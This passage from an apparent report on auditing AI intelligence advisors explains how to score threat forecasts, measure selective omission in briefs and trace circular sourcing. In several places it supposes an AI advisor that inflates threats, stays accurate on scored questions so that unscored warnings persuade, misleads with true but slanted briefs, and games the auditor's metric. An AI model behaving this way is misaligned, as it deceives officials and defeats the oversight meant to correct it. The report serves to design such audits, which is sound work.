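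- The scale and rounding rules for any score in the output. A change from "chance this year" to "chance in the next 12 months" could otherwise look like drift.

Even with a complete log, an agency may not be able to tell that a model has changed. In Facchini's audit, the preference that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 showed for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, while the recorded model name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the run only once, so the rise may have been noise. An agency could run the same small set of case files every week to see how much the scores normally vary and roughly when they began to change.

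An agency that only rents access to a model may find it hard to keep old versions. Providers had retired or withdrawn three of Facchini's four original models within the year, and OpenAI has scheduled the fourth for shutdown in January 2027, with three months' notice instead of the six in its policy. An agency that runs the model on its own computers can keep a working copy of every version, but one that rents access should run each new version and the old one on the same files before the provider withdraws the old one.

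## Can the advisor's warnings be scored when nuclear crises are so rare?

An auditor has to compare the advisor's forecasts with what happened to catch an AI advisor that has overstated every threat since its first day, because rerunning old case files can't reveal it. This comparison works well for frequent events such as missile tests but very badly for nuclear crises, which are rare.

### How a score reveals inflation

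The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score. The auditor records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the forecast probability and squares the difference. The score is the average over all forecasts, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. For example, a forecast of a 40 percent chance that the rival will test a missile this month scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 if the rival launches and (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 if it doesn't.

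Suppose the true chance of an event is 30 percent every month. In the long run, an advisor that says 30 percent will have an average squared error of 0.21, and one that says 40 percent will have 0.22. The gap is only 0.01, the square of the 0.1 inflation, so it takes many forecasts to notice.

To work out how many, the auditor can compare two explanations of the record: the true chance is 40 percent, as the advisor says, or it is 30 percent. The odds start even. A month without a test has a probability of 70 percent under the lower figure and 60 percent under the advisor's, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 30 percent by 0.7/0.6, or 1.167. A month with a test multiplies them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying, and statisticians call the result a log-likelihood comparison. If the true chance is 30 percent, the average gain per question is

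0.3 × ln(0.75) + 0.7 × ln(1.167) = −0.0863 + 0.1079 = 0.0216

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or 2.996. Dividing by 0.0216 gives about 139, so roughly 140 independent questions would expose the advisor, which takes about a year at twelve questions a month. If the advisor said 35 percent instead of 40, exposing it would take about 530 questions, because halving the inflation roughly quadruples the number needed.

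### Checking after every forecast

Most auditors would want to check the record before 140 outcomes have accumulated. But an ordinary significance test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate only if the auditor runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. An auditor who tests ten times at even intervals, stopping at the first significant result, will accuse an honest advisor about 19 percent of the time.

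*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) avoids this problem with e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. You can think of it as the result of a bet in which the auditor starts with one dollar and bets against the advisor at the advisor's own odds. In the missile example, each month with a test multiplies the auditor's money by 0.75 and each month without one multiplies it by 1.167, as above. If the advisor's 40 percent is correct, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1.167 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to make money.

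A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the auditor's dollar has at most a 5 percent chance of ever growing to $20, however often the auditor checks. To limit the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, the auditor sets the threshold at $100.

The auditor has to choose each bet before the outcome is known, and a poor choice wastes evidence. A bet designed for a true chance of 30 percent slowly loses money if the true chance is 35, even though the advisor is still inflating by 5 points. The auditor can remedy this by splitting the dollar among several bets, which is valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value. Splitting it three ways would add at most about 50 questions to the 140.

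A running test can also catch errors that a single test at the end would miss. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used e-values to check forecasts of consumer prices in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The models' failures clustered in particular episodes, such as the price surge after the pandemic, and tests on the full period often missed them. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so an advisor that was too calm in its first year and too alarmed in its second could look well calibrated over both years despite a large drift.

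Overlapping forecasts complicate the scoring. If the advisor gives the chance of a clash in the next 12 months every week, one clash settles up to 52 forecasts at once. Under one rule that Grob and colleagues describe, the auditor would keep 52 accounts and wait until the average of their highest balances reached about $215 instead of $20. Short forecast periods that don't overlap are much better.

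### Nearly a thousand years of forecasts

Suppose the true risk of a nuclear crisis is 1 percent a year and the advisor's estimate is 2 percent. The steps are the same as before.

| | Missile test: advisor says 40%, truth is 30% | Nuclear crisis: advisor says 2%, truth is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens: odds multiply by | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| It doesn't happen: odds multiply by | 1.167 | 1.0102 |
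| Average logarithmic gain per question | 0.0216 | 0.00312 |
| Questions needed for odds of 20 to 1, on average | About 140 | About 960 |
| Questions needed if the event never happens | About 20 | About 295 |

Each nuclear question takes a year to answer, so the auditor needs about 960 years on average to detect inflation, and about 295 years even if no crisis occurs. One crisis would halve the odds that the advisor is inflating the threat, offsetting the evidence from 68 years without one. E-values don't help here because they let the auditor check the results more often but don't supply more events.

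The Brier score does not separate the advisors any better, averaging 0.0099 for the honest one and 0.0100 for the inflating one. An advisor that forecast 0 percent every year would also average 0.0100, so an auditor could not tell from the score whether an advisor was reporting double the true risk or no risk at all.

Gross inflation is easier to detect. The advisor in the opening example ended up putting the chance of a nuclear alert within the year at 30 percent. If the true chance had stayed at 5 percent, ten years without an alert would favor that figure over the advisor's by about 20 to 1. But the advisor would have been giving leaders estimates six times too high for that whole decade.

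How quickly the warnings can be scored depends on what counts as a crisis. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig's dataset lists 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, or about one every three years. If crises occur at random, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 30 percent. If an advisor said 40 percent each year, it would take about 140 years to expose the exaggeration. An auditor would have many more cases by also counting crises in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and fewer by requiring that nuclear forces go on alert. Able Archer would count only if the definition included crises that just one side noticed.

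Suppose the advisor is forecasting nuclear use in war, which has not happened in the 81 years since Nagasaki. Such a record is only about 2.3 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1 percent as it is if the risk is 2 percent. Even at 3.7 percent a year, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of 81 years without nuclear use.

This is why well-informed people can disagree about nuclear risk for decades without anyone being proved wrong. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. If no such catastrophe happens by 2045, that will favour the superforecasters by odds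 of only 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. At the same yearly rates, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take more than 1,400 years without one.

Earlier surveys are hard to compare with the advisor's estimates because they asked about different events. The figures that Williams and colleagues collected range from 2.2 percent a year for a nuclear attack, in a 2005 survey, to about 0.1 percent for nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, according to experts in 2022. An auditor should therefore check that the advisor's definition stays fixed, because an advisor could otherwise raise its estimate twentyfold by switching from the second event to the first.

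### What scoring has achieved with human analysts

Scoring forecasts on ordinary political questions is practical, and the results are encouraging. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa made by Canadian government analysts between 2005 and 2011. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. A forecaster who assigned every event the overall base rate would have scored 0.240. The analysts improved on that by 0.182 because they were good at separating events that happened from events that didn't, but lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration.

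The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied were mainly at fault for being underconfident. They would have been better calibrated if, for example, every 75 percent forecast had been 90 percent and every 25 percent forecast had been 10 percent. The underconfidence was greater on questions that mattered more to policymakers. An AI advisor whose forecasts on important questions became steadily more extreme would be departing from this pattern, but it might also be correcting real underconfidence.

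The average forecast was within about 0.6 percentage points of the frequency of the events, but this doesn't rule out a slant toward overstating danger, because a "yes" in this dataset could be good or bad news. Analysts judged it very unlikely, for example, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war, and almost certain that distrust would prevent an alliance. An analyst who overstated every danger would have given probabilities that were too high on some questions and too low on others, and the errors could have cancelled out in the average. An auditor looking for threat inflation should first rewrite every question so that "yes" is the more dangerous outcome.

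The scored forecasts also made up only 39 percent of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. Mandel and Barnes left out conditional forecasts, forecasts too vague to express as a number, and forecasts with an ambiguous outcome. A quarter of the judgments were explanations of why something had happened, which nobody can score this way. In a brief on a nuclear rival, the most alarming judgment may well be an explanation, such as the claim that an exercise was really a rehearsal.

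Tetlock and Mellers, psychologists whose research group won a large forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, suspected that the Canadian questions were easy. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), they noted that more than half of the forecasts had scored 0 or 0.01, which is almost perfect. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later analysis of 3,622 forecasts, did not support that suspicion, because the analysts had done as well on their key judgments as on the rest.

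Tetlock and Mellers raise another objection that is harder to answer. If an analyst gives a high probability to a fatal clash between China and Japan and none occurs, the analyst can say that it almost happened or that it will happen soon, and may be right. They also point out that the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although missing a world war is far worse than a false alarm. An advisor that inflates threats could use both arguments to defend every overestimate. The best answer is probably to keep caution out of the probabilities, because officials can decide to prepare for a 1 percent risk without the advisor reporting it as 5 percent.

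Few agencies could run such an audit today. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. Even the Canadian analysts put numbers only in internal drafts and gave their readers words instead. Mandel and Irwin found that accuracy suffers substantially when readers have to interpret those words themselves, so an advisor with an excellent internal score could still mislead its readers.

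### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, several matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test on real-world questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

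*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, that those forecasters worked mostly alone, and that few of the questions resemble what decision-makers ask. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. The company has an obvious interest in disputing the result, but its point about copying matters for an audit. An advisor that copied market prices on missile tests would score well on those questions, but its score would not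 measure its judgment on secret questions that have no market. The auditor should therefore hide such prices from the advisor when testing it.

The evidence is thinner for the kinds of forecast that nuclear assessments need. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The systems have probably improved since, but nobody has published a good measure of how much.

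### Scoring smaller events instead

Because nuclear crises are so rare, the main remedy is to score the advisor's forecasts of more common events that might lead to one, such as missile tests, border incidents and mobilisations. An advisor that covers ten rivals could easily face a dozen questions a month about such events. The auditor should write the questions, because an advisor that chose its own could avoid those where it was inflating the threat. Each question also needs a deadline and a precise definition of the event. About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too loose.

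The auditor can also break a nuclear forecast into steps and score each one. In this invented example, the advisor gives honest probabilities for the early steps but doubles the probability of the last.

| Step | True chance | Advisor says |
|---|---|---|
| The rival mobilises this year | 20% | 20% |
| A border clash follows, if it mobilises | 25% | 25% |
| A nuclear alert follows, if there is a clash | 20% | 40% |
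| All three | 1% | 2% |

It takes about 33 outcomes to show at odds of 20 to 1 that a probability is 20 percent and not 40. If the advisor had doubled the probability of the first step, mobilisation, the auditor could ask about it every year and expose the inflation in about 33 years, or much sooner with similar questions about other rivals. But the last step can be scored only after both a mobilisation and a clash, which happen together in one year out of 20. Exposing a doubled probability there would take about 650 years. Asking about ten unrelated pairs of rivals would reduce that to 65. Breaking up the forecast is still worthwhile, because it shows the auditor which step the alarm depends on, and other experts can then argue about that step.

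An advisor's accuracy on smaller events carries over to its nuclear judgments only if the same habits produce both. An advisor that has learned to exaggerate all bad news will probably exaggerate the chance of missile tests too, and scoring will reveal this. But an advisor that predicts every launch correctly will get an excellent score even if it takes each launch as a sign that the rival wants war.

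The smaller events must also be relevant to nuclear danger. The forecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. A North Korean nuclear test didn't change the median forecast. The events most closely connected with nuclear war are also rare, and the frequent ones may have little bearing on it.

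The best direct evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered short-run questions, questions about catastrophes by 2100, and some in between, such as whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or 2030. Once 38 of the 172 questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy with their long-run estimates. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Nobody knows yet whose long-run estimates were right, so this doesn't prove that short-run skill fails to carry over to long-run questions. But an auditor who learned that an advisor was very accurate on missile tests would have little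 reason to prefer its nuclear estimate to a much lower one.

An AI advisor could easily answer small questions accurately while inflating the threat on large ones. Its developer can train it on questions with known answers, but this corrects its errors on border incidents, not on nuclear war. An advisor with a persistent aim would also have good reason to be honest when it expected to be scored, since a good record would make its unscored warnings more persuasive.

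Good average scores can also hide large differences between regions. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two older models on whether conflicts would escalate. In countries with little news coverage, one of Meta's Llama models did exactly as well as a rule that always predicted escalation, and only a quarter of its warnings were right. In 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, GPT-4o was right 96 percent of the time, but it never predicted escalation and missed all five escalations. Current models are much better, but an auditor should still score each rival separately and compare the results with simple rules.

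More capable models may still exaggerate the worst case. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as measles cases or prices in a hyperinflation. For each quantity, the models gave a range of values with probabilities. Over long periods, more capable models tended to make worse forecasts, mainly because they set the top of the range too high. But when Merrill and colleagues scored yes-or-no forecasts from a simulated strategy game, the more capable models looked better.

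They didn't test military data, but some crises may have a similar shape, with incidents multiplying for months and then stopping. An auditor can ask the advisor how many border incidents there will be next quarter, and for a figure that it thinks the real number has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The real number should exceed that figure about one time in ten. If it almost never does, the advisor's worst cases are too high, even if its yes-or-no forecasts score well.

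## What do checks of factual accuracy miss?

An AI advisor can alarm its readers without making any forecasts, which are all an auditor can score. It can select true reports about what a rival has already done and arrange them so that readers conclude for themselves that an attack is coming. An auditor who checks each sentence of the brief against the sources will find no errors.

### Two true briefs from the same ten reports

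Suppose the advisor receives ten reports on a nuclear-armed rival in one week. An analyst labels each report alarming or reassuring and gives it a weight from 1 (background) to 3 (evidence that could change the conclusion).

| | Report | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rival began its autumn missile exercise with 12 launchers; in spring it used 6 | Alarming | 2 |
| 2 | A launcher unit left its base at night | Alarming | 2 |
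| 3 | Fuel deliveries to that base rose 30 percent in a month | Alarming | 1 |
| 4 | A general said the country would answer any provocation | Alarming | 1 |
| 5 | A new source, whom nobody has tested, says officers have lost their leave | Alarming | 2 |
| 6 | Last autumn's exercise used 14 launchers | Reassuring | 2 |
| 7 | The rival gave its neighbours two weeks' notice of the exercise | Reassuring | 2 |
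| 8 | The launcher unit returned after two days | Reassuring | 2 |
| 9 | Satellite photographs show no activity at the warhead stores | Reassuring | 3 |
| 10 | The rival confirmed trade talks for next month | Reassuring | 1 |

From these reports the advisor could write an alarming brief:

> General vows to answer any provocation. A launcher unit left its base under cover of darkness this week as the rival began a missile exercise with 12 launchers, twice as many as in spring. Fuel deliveries to the base have jumped 30 percent in a month, and a source reports that officers have lost their leave. The rival had told its neighbours about the exercise.

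It could also write a calm one:

> The rival gave its neighbours two weeks' notice of its autumn missile exercise, which involves 12 launchers, down from 14 last autumn. Satellite photographs show no activity at its warhead stores. A launcher unit is back at its base after a two-day outing. The rival has confirmed trade talks for next month.

Most of the difference between the two briefs comes from what they leave out. The alarming brief omits the quiet warhead stores and the launcher unit's return, while the calm one omits the fuel, the cancelled leave and the general's remark. Order matters too, because the alarming brief opens with a threat and leaves the advance notice until the end, which a busy reader may not reach. It also emphasizes the general's remark by making it the headline, although the remark has the lowest weight in the file.

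One brief also compares the 12 launchers with the spring figure, which was half as high, while the other compares them with last autumn's, which was higher. The alarming brief omits that its source is untested, calling it only "a source." Both briefs use loaded wording, with "vows" and "under cover of darkness" in one and "outing" in the other.

The categories overlap, and researchers divide them differently. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) lists eight types of omission in news stories, including missing background, missing comparisons and downplayed risks. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) includes two real summaries of the same BBC article. A person wrote that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A language model wrote that the country had been hit by a "growing scandal" over meat products.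 Both summaries can be accurate, but the second also influences how readers feel about the facts.

### Why a fact-checker passes both briefs

A fact-checker takes each sentence in a brief, finds the report behind it and asks whether the report supports it. If an alarming brief leaves out the warhead stores, the checker has no reason to look them up. The check also misses the order of the sentences and the choice of headline, because these aren't claims.

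Most tests of honesty in language models share this limit. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish fabrication, omission, and true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested for fabrication, but only nine tested for omission and three touched on misleading framing. They suggest that a strategically deceptive system might prefer true but misleading statements because these are the hardest to detect and penalise. Lie detectors don't necessarily help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tries to catch models stating things they believe to be false and deliberately leaves out misleading statements that are true, so even a perfect detector of that kind would flag neither brief.

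### Measures that start from the file

An auditor can work in the opposite direction, starting with the file and asking what became of each report. The simplest measure is the carry-over ratio:

C = (a / A) ÷ (r / R)

Here A is the number of alarming reports in the file and a is the number of those that appear in the brief, while R and r are the same counts for reassuring reports. A ratio of 1 means the advisor includes both kinds of report at the same rate. The alarming brief uses all five alarming reports and one of the five reassuring ones, so its ratio is (5/5) ÷ (1/5) = 5. The calm brief uses two of the five alarming reports (the exercise and the launcher unit's trip) and all five reassuring ones, so its ratio is (2/5) ÷ (5/5) = 0.4.

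One brief contains too few reports for a reliable ratio, and if none are reassuring, the auditor would be dividing by zero. It is better to add up the counts over many briefs before calculating the ratio. Suppose the advisor receives five reports of each kind every week, normally carries over about half of each, and makes each choice independently. An auditor who compared one year with the next would then have about an 80 percent chance of noticing a rise in the ratio from 1 to 1.4.

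Similar measures already exist. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) had models summarise court opinions for readers in different roles, and compared how much favourable and unfavourable content each summary included. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) compared each source document's chance of being covered in a summary with the average for all the documents.

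An advisor could keep the count balanced by including trivial reassurance, so the auditor should also measure the weight of the evidence left out. The alarming brief includes all 8 points of alarming weight but only 2 of the 10 points of reassuring weight, so its ratio by weight is (8/8) ÷ (2/10) = 5, the same as by count. If the advisor replaced the advance notice with the trade talks, the ratio by count would still be 5, but the ratio by weight would double to 10. The three-level weights come from *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a method for detecting deceptive answers that divides the source into single facts and scores how far the answer omits, distorts, sidesteps or blurs each one.

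The auditor can list every caveat in the reports that the advisor used and count how many appear in its assessments. The auditor should count caveats from alarming and reassuring reports separately, because an advisor that is merely terse will drop both, while one that inflates threats might drop "untested" from an alarming report and keep "cloud covered part of the site" beside a reassuring photograph.

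These counts don't measure ordering, emphasis or loaded wording. To measure their effect, the auditor can use two groups of readers who don't know what the auditor is looking for. One group reads only the brief, the other reads the whole file, and both estimate the chance of an attack. If the first group's average is 25 percent and the second's is 8 percent, the brief has raised the estimate by 17 percentage points. Both groups answer at the same time, so a general change in how people see the rival should affect them about equally.

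Researchers have run similar experiments on shoppers and people searching the web. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), some readers saw only search results, while others also saw an AI summary made only from the headlines and snippets in those results, so it added no new facts. *First Impressions* (2026) also tests whether reading the summary before or after the reviews it summarises makes a difference. An auditor could similarly give people who had read the brief the full file afterwards. If their estimates stayed high, the full evidence would not have corrected the brief's effect.

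The drawback is the number of readers needed. If individual estimates typically vary by about 15 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 140 readers in each group, and detecting a 5-point rise in the gap from one year to the next takes about 280 in each group each year. Few agencies could find that many people with the right clearances. A language model might stand in for some of them. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models can often predict how readers will probably interpret a misleading message, but are less reliable at identifying how it misleads, particularly when it does so by leaving out information.

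### How often do ordinary summaries change the slant?

Language models change the tone of what they summarise even when nobody wants them to, so an auditor needs to know how much change is normal. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small, older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two classifications differed in 21.86 percent of cases.

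When summarizing the interviews, all four models made the tone more positive slightly more often than they made it more negative. GPT-3.5 did so in 14.2 and 10.6 percent of summaries, respectively. An auditor who counted only how often the tone changed would have found a problem in nearly a quarter of GPT-3.5's summaries, but no slant toward alarm.

Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 one-sentence news summaries from 27 older systems. They counted a summary as framed if it pushed a particular interpretation through wording, emphasis or omission. The larger models often framed the news more than the people who wrote the original summaries. In political news, nearly all the most capable models exceeded the human rate of about 53 percent, and many exceeded the human rate of 31 percent in health and science. These figures don't give the direction of the framing, so a reassuring frame counts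 the same as an alarming one.

The evidence on caveats is more recent. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average opinion of 129 volunteers better than a typical volunteer's did. Most of the five main models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The table shows results for three larger models, as percentages of all rewrites.

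| Model | Science rewritten as news: more certain | Science rewritten as news: less certain | Radiology paraphrased: more certain | Radiology paraphrased: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4 tended to make claims sound more doubtful when it rewrote science as news and more certain when it paraphrased radiology reports. An agency therefore can't assume that its advisor will treat caveats in intelligence reports the way it treats them elsewhere, and has to measure this on its own files.

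Telling a model to keep the original certainty helps only partly. When Belem and colleagues gave this instruction with two other constraints, the share of distorted news rewrites fell from 64.3 to 41.9 percent. The remaining errors were split about evenly between too much certainty and too much doubt, which would reduce a drift toward alarm. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), however, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds that a summary would overgeneralize a study's conclusions.

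Small changes could add up to a drift, because an advisor may use its own earlier briefs as background. When Belem and colleagues had a small Claude model paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a more reassuring pattern over longer chains. They had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along 100 times, with each copy of the model seeing only the previous message. Half the hedges disappeared at the first step. But ten versions of a text, ranging from very tentative to extremely assertive, all ended at about the same moderate level of confidence. Strong emotion faded, and arguments for and against a policy survived about equally well.

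This is evidence against the idea that AI retellings naturally become more and more alarming. But tentative texts in this experiment became more assertive, which is a concern for intelligence, where honest reports are often full of hedges. When a text contained several competing arguments, valid but less persuasive ones also tended to disappear. A dull reassuring fact, such as a unit returning to its base, might disappear in the same way.

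### Can automated judges notice what is missing?

Nobody could compare thousands of briefs with their files by hand, so an auditor would probably use a language model as a judge. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on notes of medical consultations. They made 500 flawed copies of accurate notes, removing one fact from 298 and adding or altering something in the other 202. Eight versions of a judge then scored the flawed and accurate notes.

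When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed note lower than its accurate version 79 to 94 percent of the time, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, they did so 50 to 63 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had found a similar weakness in earlier models, even when they were given the original and the shortened text side by side. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to point at.

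The judge did better when it had to list the facts in the consultation first and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method, which also gave the judge time to reason, caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the accurate ones. Another caught 24.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent. Both failed when the note mentioned the omitted fact somewhere else. People are not much better at finding omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them, though they did no worse on omissions than on other errors.

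A judge that overlooks omissions will understate the carry-over ratio. Suppose the advisor carries over 80 percent of alarming reports and 40 percent of reassuring ones, so the true ratio is 2. If the judge notices only 37 percent of the omissions and counts the rest as included, it will report rates of about 93 and 78 percent, for a ratio of 1.2. The auditor can correct for this by removing known facts from some briefs and measuring how many of those omissions the judge misses.

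Cai and colleagues got better results with DECOR, a method that scores facts one at a time. They tested it on 600 answers from a model in situations that encouraged it to deceive, such as selling a risky investment. Two experts decided which answers were deceptive. DECOR ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent when the researchers asked a model to judge the answers directly. Without the weights, DECOR's figure fell to 91 percent. In a test on 47 longer conversations, it was only 65.4 percent, which is probably a better guide to how well DECOR would work on an advisor that spreads its slant over many briefs.

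Making a judge more suspicious also produces more false alarms. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that ordinary models missed many misleading omissions in news previews, while reasoning models caught more of them but also treated harmless ones as misleading. This is another reason to keep the same judge throughout an audit.

### If every summary leaves something out, what counts as slant?

An official could fairly object that every brief omits nearly everything in the file, and that there is no neutral way to choose what to include. Even the standards for balance conflict. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) measured political balance in news summaries both by whether each side got equal space and by whether the summary matched the proportions in its sources. Suppose a file has two alarming reports and eight reassuring ones, and the brief has room for five. Equal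 space would require both alarming reports, while matching the file would require only one. If one of the alarming reports says that warheads are moving, a good analyst might ignore both standards and write only about that report.

Human-written summaries are not a definitive standard for comparison. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They also had two models rate the importance of the same details. The models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

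An auditor can look for drift without a neutral selection by keeping one selection rule fixed and measuring how far the advisor's choices move. A carry-over ratio that has been 2 for years may just reflect the job of warning, but if it climbs to 4 on the same kinds of evidence, the advisor's choices have changed, whatever the right ratio is. A written rule can make ratings more consistent. In the study by Fox and colleagues, agreement on importance rose to 0.66 with a written rule, although they also changed one of the models and some of the details. *OmitEHR* (2026) instead learns from doctors' past summaries how likely a doctor would be to include each sentence of a patient's record. An agency could train a similar rule on briefs from before the AI advisor arrived and then freeze it. The rule would inherit the old analysts' biases, but they would stay the same every year.

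Like rerunning old case files, this approach can't expose an advisor that has been slanted from the start. It is also unreliable when new kinds of evidence appear. If the rival starts moving real warheads, an honest advisor should give more space to alarming reports, but a frozen rule would flag this as drift. Rerunning fixed case files avoids this error because the evidence stays the same, but it only tests how the advisor handles old evidence.

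People can also disagree about whether a piece of evidence is alarming or reassuring. A photograph of a quiet warhead store is reassuring unless the rival has already moved the warheads, so an auditor who believed that had happened would count it as alarming. An advisor that learned how the auditor calculated the ratio could also keep it steady while making its headlines and word choice more alarming, and probably only the blind readers would notice.

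The most serious failure arises when the advisor chooses which reports go into the file that its brief is checked against. Suppose it searches the agency's databases for signs of an attack and finds nine alarming reports and one reassuring one. If it includes all ten in the brief, it scores a perfect 1, and blind readers of the full file will be as frightened as readers of the brief. To detect this slant, the auditor has to compare the brief with everything it could have retrieved, including reports the advisor never opened.

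## What can tracing the sources reveal?

An AI advisor that chooses which reports to cite can make thin evidence look strong by citing the same information several times. A brief might support one claim with a secret report, a newspaper story and an allied government's assessment, all based on a single informant. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. In a provenance audit, the auditor traces each claim to its original sources and counts them.

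### Following twelve citations to their origins

The audit has six steps:

1. List the claims in the brief and mark each as alarming, reassuring or neutral.
2. Look up every cited document to check that it exists.
3. Read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the claim. "Trucks arrived at the base" does not support "warheads arrived at the base."
4. Follow the document's own sources back to whoever or whatever observed the event, such as a person, a camera or an intercepted message.
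5. Merge all the citations that share an origin. If documents don't name their sources, shared mistakes can help. Two reports that misspell a village in the same odd way probably come from the same place.
6. Record how each origin could have known, how reliable it has been, what it gains from being believed and whether its past errors leaned toward alarm.

In this invented example, a brief says that a rival has moved nuclear warheads to a base near the border, and gives twelve citations.

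| | Cited document | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secret report from an army officer who heard that trucks had brought warheads | Officer |
| 2 | Second report from the same officer | Officer |
| 3 | Assessment by an allied service that had read the first report | Officer |
| 4 | Newspaper story quoting an official who had read it | Officer |
| 5 | News agency's version of the newspaper story | Officer |
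| 6 | Think-tank paper citing the newspaper | Officer |
| 7 | The advisor's own brief from March | Officer |
| 8 | Commercial satellite photograph of covered trucks | Photograph |
| 9 | Image analyst's note on the photograph | Photograph |
| 10 | Database entry summarising the note | Photograph |
| 11 | Intercepted message asking for extra guards at the base | Message |
| 12 | Weekly summary quoting the message | Message |

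The twelve citations come from three independent original sources. Only the officer mentions warheads, and he heard about them from someone else. The trucks and the extra guards would also fit a delivery of ordinary ammunition.

Miscounting the sources can inflate a threat even if every document was written honestly. Suppose the chance that the warheads had moved was 5 percent before any of these reports, and each independent report is 1.5 times as likely to appear if they have moved as if they haven't. Three such reports multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, which raises the probability to 15 percent. A reader who took all twelve citations as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5¹², or about 130, and get 87 percent.

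A count of three is still slightly generous, because seven of the citations lead to the officer. The auditor can allow for this by calculating the effective number of sources:

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one origin's share of the citations. With shares of 7/12, 3/12 and 2/12, N is about 2.3. N would be 3 if each origin accounted for four citations, and close to 1 if nearly all the citations led to the officer.

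### Curveball
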